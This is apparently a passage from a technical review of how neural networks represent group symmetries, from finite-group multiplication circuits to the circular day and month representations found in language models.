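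*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested several ways of scoring SAEs for language models and found that a form of probing with few latents was the most reliable. On artificial data with known features, probe accuracy broadly tracked how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. But accuracy reached its ceiling early. In the simplest tasks, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99%, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites work in which SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on probing tests, and other work in which ordinary probes on raw activations outperformed probes on SAEs.

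These findings suggest that probes can detect large differences between SAEs but are a poor guide to whether individual latents are correct. In the toy model, the latents can be compared with the true features, and the results are consistent with those from the probes. A stronger test for real networks would be to change one latent, apply M to its direction and check whether the network's output for a rotated image changes in the matching way. This would test the predicted feature itself rather than only the information in it.

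### How each method grows with the group

The methods differ most in how they scale to larger groups. The table gives the approximate number of weights for a layer with 256 neurons and an SAE with 2,048 latents, the sizes Erdogan and Lucic used in their original experiments. The larger group has 16 rotations, each with and without a reflection, as in Gorton's experiment.

| Method | Group of 4 | Group of 32 |
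|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE with 2,048 latents | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Plain SAE with 2,048 latents for each transformation | 4.2 million | 34 million |
| Group crosscoder with 2,048 latents | 2.6 million | 17 million |
| Equivariant SAE with 2,048 latents | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |

A group crosscoder's encoder stays the same size, but its decoder needs another block for every transformation. The table's comparison also favors the crosscoder, because each latent responds to a feature in only one orientation. To cover 2,048 features in all 32 versions, it could need 32 times as many latents, each with 32 blocks, for a total of more than 550 million weights. Its size would then grow with the square of the group's size.

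The equivariant SAE needs only one matrix for rotations and one for reflections, each with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, however many rotations there are. But all its features must transform according to the same matrices. A group crosscoder can record a detector that has no rotated copies, or whose copies behave differently at some angles, while in an equivariant SAE these cases show up as errors. A researcher who wants to find gaps in a feature family might therefore prefer the group crosscoder despite its larger size, at least for one layer and a small group.

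Both methods still require running the original network on the transformed images. Crosscoders also take more computation to train than their number of latents suggests. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate SAEs for the 18 layers of a language model. The layers correspond to the transformed images in Gorton's experiment. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a lower loss, but in large training runs it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

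Researchers have tried these methods only on small, discrete groups. In the shapes, galaxy and blood-cell experiments, Erdogan and Lucic used the four quarter-turns or the eight rotations and reflections of a square. A group crosscoder can't store a separate block for every angle of a continuous rotation. The equivariant SAE could use a matrix for a very small turn, but it would have to apply that matrix many times, and small errors would build up. For example, an error that stretched a direction by 1% at each step would make it 36% too long after 31 steps.

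## Networks trained to multiply in a finite group

A network that classifies photographs has to learn much besides symmetry, so researchers can simplify the problem by training a small network on a task defined entirely by a finite group. The network receives two members of the group, a and b, and has to output their product ab. The data set is the group's multiplication table, so researchers can test every possible input, and they know all of the task's symmetries.

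Multiplying a on the left by g and b on the right by h changes the answer from ab to gabh. Replacing (a, b) by (ah⁻¹, hb) leaves the answer unchanged, because h⁻¹ and h cancel. Any network that always answers correctly follows these rules in its answers, but not necessarily in its hidden layers or its scores for wrong answers, so researchers learn more by examining those layers and scores.

### Addition on a circle

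Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, so counting starts again at 0 after 112. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under this addition. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delay is called grokking.

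They found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. The method is easier to follow modulo 5, where each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network looks up the cosine and sine of 216 degrees, (−0.81, −0.59), and of 288 degrees, (0.31, −0.95). It then combines them using two trigonometric identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

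sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, which is two steps, matching 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c, with angle γ, the score cos(α + β − γ). It can also repeat the calculation with a different step size and add the scores.

| Candidate answer | Score with 72° steps | Score with 144° steps | Sum |
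|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Modulo 113, a single step size would leave the nearest wrong answers with scores of 0.998, so the network needs several. Nanda and colleagues' network used five, which they call key frequencies. In the language of groups, the cosine and sine at one frequency are the coordinates of a two-dimensional irreducible representation, and adding a number to the input rotates them. (Language models arrange days and months in similar circles.)

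The evidence for this account is strong. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A single frequency explained most of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Removing any key frequency from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced it by 70%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same periodic features and identities in a model that adds numbers shown as images.

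Not every network adds in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, describe one alternative, in which the scores are proportional to

|cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β − γ)

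The extra factor breaks a symmetry of the task. Modulo 5, the pairs (3, 4) and (0, 2) have the same sum, but with 72-degree steps the factor is 0.81 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second. With 144-degree steps the values swap, so a network that uses both frequencies can compensate where either one is weak. Both mechanisms give correct answers and contain the same sines and cosines. Replacing (a, b) with (a − h, b + h) and checking whether the scores at one frequency change would distinguish them.

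A researcher also has to use the right group. Earlier work found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used almost every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was an artefact of using the frequencies for addition. The non-zero numbers form a different group under multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, they are the powers of 3: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying therefore means adding exponents, and when the numbers are put in this order, the network again uses only a few frequencies.

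### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same method for every finite group. Their main example was S5, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The product ab means doing shuffle b and then shuffle a, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

In their account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of an irreducible representation and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then gives each candidate c the score

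trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = trace ρ(abc⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the shuffle that moves nothing, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the score is 2cos(α + β − γ), so the circle method is a special case.

For S5, one can start with the 5×5 matrices that permute the slots. Each matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every card that stays in place, so its trace counts those cards. Removing the part that never changes leaves the four-dimensional "standard" irreducible representation, whose trace is one less. This smaller trace is therefore 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

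In the main network, the traces of two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. These were the standard representation and the sign, which is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The input weights used 17 of 120 possible independent directions, as expected for one 4×4 matrix and one number. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign, and two never fired.

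The evidence for the multiplication step was less direct. Only about 11% of the variation in the standard neurons matched ρ(ab), and most of the rest matched ρ(a) or ρ(b) separately. Removing the ρ(ab) part increased the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while removing the other parts had no effect. This shows that the network uses information about ab in this form, but not how its neurons compute it.

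Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups and two architectures. Which irreducible representations a network used depended on its random starting weights, so they could not predict exactly which features it would use from the group alone.

### Sorting shuffles into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design on S5 and S6 (the shuffles of six cards). But they found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets.

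Shuffles of three cards can illustrate cosets. Here 231 means the shuffle that moves the card in slot 1 to slot 2, the card in slot 2 to slot 3 and the card in slot 3 to slot 1. The shuffles that leave the card in slot 1 in place, 123 and 132, form a subgroup H, which is a smaller group inside the group of all the shuffles. Multiplying every member of H by a fixed shuffle g gives a left coset (gH) if g is on the left and a right coset (Hg) if g is on the right.

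| Slot k | Left coset: the card in slot 1 goes to slot k | Right coset: the card in slot k goes to slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, 132 | 123, 132 |
| 2 | 213, 231 | 213, 312 |
| 3 | 312, 321 | 231, 321 |

A neuron can help detect whether ab returns the first card to slot 1. This happens if b sends the card to some slot k and a sends the card in slot k to slot 1. The neuron's output therefore only has to depend on the left coset of b, which specifies where b sends the first card, and the right coset of a, which specifies the slot from which a sends a card to slot 1. If slots 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2, the neuron subtracts the value for b's coset from the value for a's.

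| | b sends the card to slot 1 | To slot 2 | To slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a moves slot 1 to slot 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a moves slot 2 to slot 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| a moves slot 3 to slot 1 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The result is zero exactly when the card returns. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so this neuron fires in three of the six other cases, and a neuron with all signs reversed fires in the remaining three. If either fires, the network can lower the scores of all shuffles that return the card to slot 1. Other neurons do the same for other pairs of starting and finishing slots. Five cards give 25 such pairs, and the neurons for all of them together identify the shuffle.

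Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and 1,455 subgroups of S6 for the one that best fitted each neuron. For more than 99% of neurons, the neuron's values varied less within the subgroup's cosets than across all inputs, and in most cases they barely varied within a coset. They then removed the neurons that did not fit any subgroup. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

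The researchers also tested the coset account by changing the networks in ways whose effects it predicts. For example, reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions should do no harm, because a sum of zero stays zero, but reversing only one should ruin the cancellation. The results matched the predictions.

### The same results without cosets

Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and {0}, so a network cannot sort the group's elements into useful cosets. The table compares average accuracies.

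| Change to the network | Shuffles of five cards (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
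| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss in both, a result that Stander and colleagues had thought the matrix account could not predict. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results gave it little support, because networks that use another mechanism also pass.

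The evidence that a network multiplies matrices has a similar weakness. The network's scores closely match the traces, but they would also match if it counted cosets. Suppose it scores each candidate c by counting the cards that ab and c send to the same slot, which is the number of cosets that contain both ab and c. Apart from a relabelling of the slots, this is also the number of cards that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which equals the standard trace plus one. Both methods would therefore rank the answers identically, with the same gaps between scores.

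The weights are ambiguous for the same reason. In the three-card example, any function that is constant on each coset is a constant plus a function built from the standard representation. Researchers who split coset neurons into irreducible representations will therefore find only a few of these representations, as Chughtai and colleagues did, even if the network never multiplies matrices.

This limit applies to symmetry checks in general. Irreducible representations and cosets both come from the structure of the group, so a mechanism that uses one will often show traces of the other. Finding the expected mathematical objects in the weights is good evidence that a network has learned the group, but much weaker evidence that it uses a particular algorithm. To tell which algorithm a network uses, researchers need predictions about details that the group does not determine.

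Some of the details were already evidence against each account. The matrix account does not explain why neurons are constant on cosets. Stander and colleagues also found that neurons for the same coset affected the output scores in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons for related subgroups had a correlation of about zero, although they often used the same irreducible representation. The coset account does not explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, since many subgroups involve several.

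### Corners of a triangle

Wu and colleagues found a more detailed pattern that explains both observations. For three cards, the relevant irreducible representation moves the corners of an equilateral triangle the same way a shuffle moves the slots. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set. For five cards, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

Each corner of the triangle has a position along any line through the triangle's centre. For a suitable line, the positions are 2, 0 and −2, which are the coset neuron's values. These values come from an irreducible representation, and they are constant on cosets because they depend only on which corner the shuffle selects. Wu and colleagues prove that a single set of weights has both properties exactly when it has this form.

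They also worked out how the neurons combine, which neither earlier account had fully explained. A single coset neuron does not have the task's symmetry. Suppose a moves slot 1 to slot 1 and b sends the first card to slot 3, so the neuron's activation is 4. If h swaps slots 1 and 3, replacing (a, b) with (ah⁻¹, hb) leaves the product unchanged but changes the neuron's sum to −4, which ReLU sets to zero.

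The symmetry returns if there are nine neurons, one for each starting slot i and finishing slot j, all with the same three values v. If a moves slot k to slot j, and b moves slot i to slot l, the neuron computes ReLU(v(k) − v(l)). It subtracts this amount from the score of every candidate that moves slot i to slot j. The total penalty for a candidate c is

Σ_i ReLU(v(a⁻¹c(i)) − v(b(i)))

If c = ab, then a⁻¹c(i) = b(i), so every term is zero. For any other candidate, let r = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, and the penalty becomes

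Σ_k ReLU(v(r(k)) − v(k))

This depends only on r, so all the symmetries of the task hold exactly. For every a and b, two of the five wrong answers get a penalty of 2 and the other three get a penalty of 4. Transforming the inputs only permutes the nine neurons, which is the kind of hidden-layer action we would expect with ReLU from the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues.

In this nine-neuron network, the scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the traces in the matrix account, but the network doesn't compute a trace or multiply two matrices of the representation. The correlation is high because the scores and the traces are both highest for the right answer and both depend only on r.

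For a general ρ-set B, the contribution to the score of c is

−Σ_{p,q in B} (p · ρ(c)q) ReLU(p · ρ(a)u − u · ρ(b)q)

where p and q are points in the set and u is the direction of the line. There is a neuron, or several that act as one, for every pair of points.

This explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, but their networks learned the standard one much more often than the other, which is the standard one multiplied by the sign. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete set of neurons has 25 for the first and 100 for the second. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, more than these networks had, and none of the 50 networks learned it. Across all the representations, the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts which ones the networks learned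 more often, but the dimension does not.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than comparing patterns by eye, so they wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a trained network. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation can make the guaranteed minimum low.

The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others in this network. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin for an input is larger than this limit, the real network must answer that input correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs whose margin is larger than the limit.

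Symmetry makes this faster than trying every input. In the idealised network, the margin is the same for all pairs (a, b), so the program calculates it once instead of 14,400 times for S5. A method as slow as trying every input would show little understanding of the network, because anyone can measure a small network's accuracy that way.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The program based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds, excluding the time needed to find the explanation. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and the average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

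The low average for ρ-sets came mainly from networks that did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons used different directions u, and in others, pairs of points were missing, much like the holes in InceptionV1's feature families. Either fault breaks the argument for exact symmetry. For the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had neurons that fitted both earlier accounts, so checking only individual neurons would not have revealed that almost half the networks worked differently as a whole.

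The coset account could still be true despite its guarantee of 0%. The program calculates a guarantee using the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The result does show that cosets alone specify too little to account for the networks' accuracy. The ρ-set explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on shuffles of four cards, and for 78% of those trained on A5, the even shuffles of five cards.

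### Why training favours single representations

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why each neuron settles on one irreducible representation. The paper proves that, in two-layer networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). This holds for any finite group and almost any random starting weights.

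They also prove that the matrices describing a neuron's weights end up with rank one, so each is the product of a column and a row. These columns and rows line up across the two input matrices and the output matrix. Wu and colleagues had observed the same pattern in ReLU networks, where it gives the points p and q and the direction u. The proof covers training on the whole multiplication table, under an approximation that holds while the network's scores are small. It therefore explains the form of the features but not how a network answers pairs it has never seen.

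For groups where order does not matter, He and colleagues also calculate the scores of a very wide network. Apart from a constant, the scores are proportional to 2 for the right answer, with smaller peaks of 1 at a² and b². In modular addition, a² means a + a. When adding 3 and 4 modulo 5, the right answer is 2 and the extra peaks are at 1 and 3. Adding 0 and 2 also gives 2, but the extra peaks are at 0 and 4. The network is always right, yet its scores for wrong answers break the symmetry. Because these violations come from the way the neurons square their inputs, they give researchers information about the mechanism that the correct answers do not.

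### Recovering the group from the weights

Researchers who know the group can look for its irreducible representations in a network. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, consider the reverse problem of finding an unknown group from the weights. Their networks receive a signal with one number for each member of a group and, rather than multiply, must give the same output when the group moves the signal.

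For a single neuron and a commutative group, the argument is similar to the proof of Shahverdi and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the neuron has a complex weight W(g) for each group member g, and its output is the squared magnitude of the weighted sum of its inputs. Two sets of weights with the same length then compute the same function only if they differ by a complex factor of magnitude 1. If the output is invariant, moving the weights by g must therefore multiply them all by the same number u(g), and these numbers satisfy u(gh) = u(g)u(h).

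For the four quarter-turns, one solution is W = (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1. Shifting these weights one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, gives (−i, 1, i, −1), which is the original list multiplied by −i. Such weights are the waves of an ordinary Fourier transform. For groups where the order of multiplication matters, the numbers become matrices, and Marchetti and colleagues prove that each block of weights is an irreducible representation multiplied by a fixed matrix.

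With a full set of these weights, one can reconstruct the multiplication table. For quarter-turns there are four waves, and each turn has a list of four weights, one from each wave:

| Turn | Weights |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Quarter | 1, i, −1, −i |
| Half | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Three-quarter | 1, −i, −1, i |

Multiplying the lists for a quarter-turn and a half-turn entry by entry gives 1, −i, −1, i, the list for a three-quarter-turn. A trained network's weights are not exact, so the method chooses the member whose list is closest to the product. Marchetti and colleagues prove that this still gives the correct table if the network is close enough to invariant and its weights are close enough to perpendicular to one another.

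The method recovered the multiplication tables of all three groups tested: the cyclic group of six elements, the six symmetries of a triangle, and a group of eight made from three independent on-off switches. Training used pairs of signals related by an unknown member of the group. The method usually succeeded even with added random noise whose standard deviation was about half that of the data.

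The researchers supplied some of the structure themselves. They set the number and size of the weight matrices to match the group's irreducible representations, and training explicitly encouraged weights at right angles. There are only two groups with six members, and their irreducible representations have different sizes, so the choice of matrix sizes already distinguished them. The group with eight members is a better test because two other groups with eight members have irreducible representations of the same sizes.

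The theorem also requires conditions that most networks do not meet. The weights in the relevant layer must be complex numbers, and different weights must compute different functions, except for the changes described above. Marchetti and colleagues do not know whether attention can satisfy the second condition. The theorem describes waves that extend over the whole group, whereas image networks usually learn edge detectors that respond to a small patch. These detectors do not multiply together in the way needed to recover the table.

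## Circles for days and months in language models

Researchers who train networks to multiply in a finite group choose the group and build the task around it. Ordinary text has few such symmetries. For example, replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" usually changes a sentence's meaning and may make it false.

The weekdays have a cyclic order, and the shifts that move every day forward by the same amount form a group, C7. The months have a similar group, C12. Some narrow tasks respect these groups exactly. For example, two days from Monday is Wednesday and two days from Tuesday is Thursday, so shifting the day in the question shifts the answer by the same amount. Language models arrange the words for days and months in circles, as a cyclic symmetry would suggest. It is less clear where the circles come from and how the models use them.

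### Finding the circles with SAEs

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible (in a different sense from irreducible representations) if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, but a circle does not, because knowing one coordinate of a point on it restricts the other.

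An SAE tends to cover such a feature with several similar latents, so the researchers grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations using only one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In the larger Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months.

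The researchers recognised these circles by eye. An automatic score based on their definition ranked the three GPT-2 groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, so it would have helped someone who didn't know what to look for. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

### Changing the day inside a model

Engels and colleagues then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

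| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but gets about as many answers right as guessing would, which is about 7 for weekdays and 12 for months. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic. The two larger models do not respect the symmetry exactly either. If they did, each would get the seven weekday questions that add the same number of days all right or all wrong, so its weekday total would be a multiple of 7, and neither total is.

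To test whether the larger models use the circles, the researchers trained a linear probe that maps each starting day to its point on a circle. They moved the activations at the day's position in the prompt to another day's point, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. For example, moving the activations for Monday to the point for Friday should change the answer to "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day.

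In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day on the circle found by the SAE also raised the new answer's score above the old one's, by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's circle. When the researchers reused both layer-8 circles in layer 6, the SAE's circle still gave a margin of 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect. This is good evidence that later layers get the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show how the models add two days to that day.

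### Why seven days form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to how often words occur together. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. The strength of their association is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

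which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Word-embedding models such as word2vec give each word a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the inner product of two embeddings approximates M_ij. The coordinates of the embeddings therefore come from the eigenvectors of the table M. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table multiplies by a single factor, its eigenvalue.)

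Now suppose that the association between two weekdays depends only on the number of days between them, going whichever way round the week is shorter. Call it C(d), with invented values of 0.8 for a day with itself and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for days one, two and three apart. The first two rows of the table, from Monday to Sunday, are

Monday: 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4

Tuesday: 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2

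Each row is the row above, shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

Number the days 0 to 6 and give day j the value cos(2πj/7). Multiplying this list by the table gives, for day i,

Σ_d C(d) cos(2π(i + d)/7), with d running from −3 to 3

Because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, the terms for d and −d combine, and the sum becomes

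[C(0) + 2C(1) cos(2π/7) + 2C(2) cos(4π/7) + 2C(3) cos(6π/7)] × cos(2πi/7)

The part in brackets is the same for every day, about 1.03 here, so the cosines form an eigenvector. The sines form another with the same eigenvalue. Together they put day j at the point (r cos(2πj/7), r sin(2πj/7)), so the seven days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon in calendar order. The radius r is √(2 × 1.03/7), about 0.54.

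The remaining eigenvectors are waves with a different number of cycles per week.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | None (all days have the same value) |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Subtracting the average embedding removes the constant wave. A plot of the two directions with the most variation then shows the one-cycle circle. Shifting every day by one place rotates this circle by a seventh of a turn. The symmetry guarantees the waves, but the values of C determine which wave is largest. If days three apart had the strongest association, the largest circle would show the days in a different order. The table doesn't record which word comes first, so the circle would look the same if the week ran backwards.

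### Testing the explanation on real text

Karkada and colleagues computed word embeddings from about 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and also examined the language model Gemma 2 2B. The months formed the predicted circle in both the embeddings and the model.

They then removed the most obvious source of the symmetry by setting every association between two months to zero. The circle still appeared in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, probably because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August", so these words are enough to put the months in order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not. The symmetry therefore extends across a large part of the vocabulary, and a researcher who looked only at how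 the months occur together would miss most of it.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested how closely real text follows the symmetry by replacing each association between two months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. In 17 million words from Wikipedia, these averages accounted for 87% of the variation. After alignment, the predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle, close to the 30 degrees that perfect symmetry would give.

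Some departures from symmetry have clear causes. "May" is also a verb, which distorts its word embedding. In Gemma, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Historical years do not repeat, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them. The real curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars.

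Symmetric statistics do not always produce a visible circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress a list of which words occur in a passage and then reconstruct it. When a network had 1,000 numbers to store a list covering 10,000 possible words, the months formed a circle. As the researchers allowed more numbers, the months moved towards right angles to one another and the circle disappeared. Letting words that occur together share directions saves space when it is short, but is unnecessary when there is enough, even though the text is just as symmetric.

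### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the derivation to any finite group and to continuous rotations of a sphere. If a group's transformations leave the associations unchanged, the embeddings consist of entries from the matrices of the group's irreducible representations, and circles are the simplest case of this.

A test with a more complicated group used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing a piece moves every chord by the same interval, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. Together these form a group of 24 operations, and the order in which they are applied matters. Averaging the associations over this group kept 82% of their variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the real ones. The main pattern was the circle of fifths, a standard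 diagram in music theory. Earlier researchers had already found it in chord embeddings but had not derived it.

For stars and constellations, the researchers compared associations in text with distances across the sky. They found a clear relationship in four star-observing guides totaling 131,000 words but none in 17 million words of Wikipedia, mainly because most uses of these words there had nothing to do with the sky. The symmetry can therefore be specific to one kind of writing. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their statistics are symmetric, and expect many families of words to have no such symmetry.

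### Measuring distance along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains such shapes without using a symmetry group. It treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For the dates of the year, for example, the distance can be the number of days between two dates. The paper assumes that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that nearby values have similar directions.

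Let u and v be the directions for two values a small distance d apart, both of length 1. If their cosine similarity is about 1 − ad² for some constant a, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2(1 − ad²) = 2ad²

so the directions are about √(2a) × d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the distance along the curve is proportional to the distance between the values, however much the curve bends.

For dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the two distances had a correlation of 0.97. Years in GPT-2 did not fit the ordinary distance, but they fitted well (0.99) on a logarithmic scale that spreads out recent years. This is weaker evidence because the researchers chose that scale after the simpler one had failed. Modell and colleagues also found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral bend up and down in a third dimension, which flat plots hide. The circulant table predicts such a bend because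 the two-cycle wave is the next largest.

### Adding without going round the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months in two steps. When asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. This differs from the method of rotating points on a circle, which a network trained only on modular addition can use.

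They showed this by finding a small subspace that holds the result in the middle layers and copying its contents from one prompt to another. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, which is 8 (for August) plus 6. On a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 would be the same point. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and the transfer never made it answer with a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both sums mean September. The intermediate result therefore lacks the symmetry of the final answer, so the model is not adding on a circle of twelve at this stage.

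The addition happens largely in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons respond periodically, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the circle for the answer became readable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

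These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, because the model could read the month from the circle, convert it to a number and then add. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the position of the starting month, where Engels and colleagues had changed it. The detailed account covers only one model, so Mistral may add differently.

### A ring or seven separate points

The circulant table gives positions only for the seven days. Researchers often draw a smooth curve through these points, which suggests that the positions between them also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

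Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations along such a curve in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer changed smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved in a straight line through the middle of the circle instead, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. So the curve predicts the model's behaviour better than a straight line does, at least near the output.

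Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made the change in layer 2 of the same model instead. The output then stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. Part of this pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday words, but a weaker version remained without those scores.

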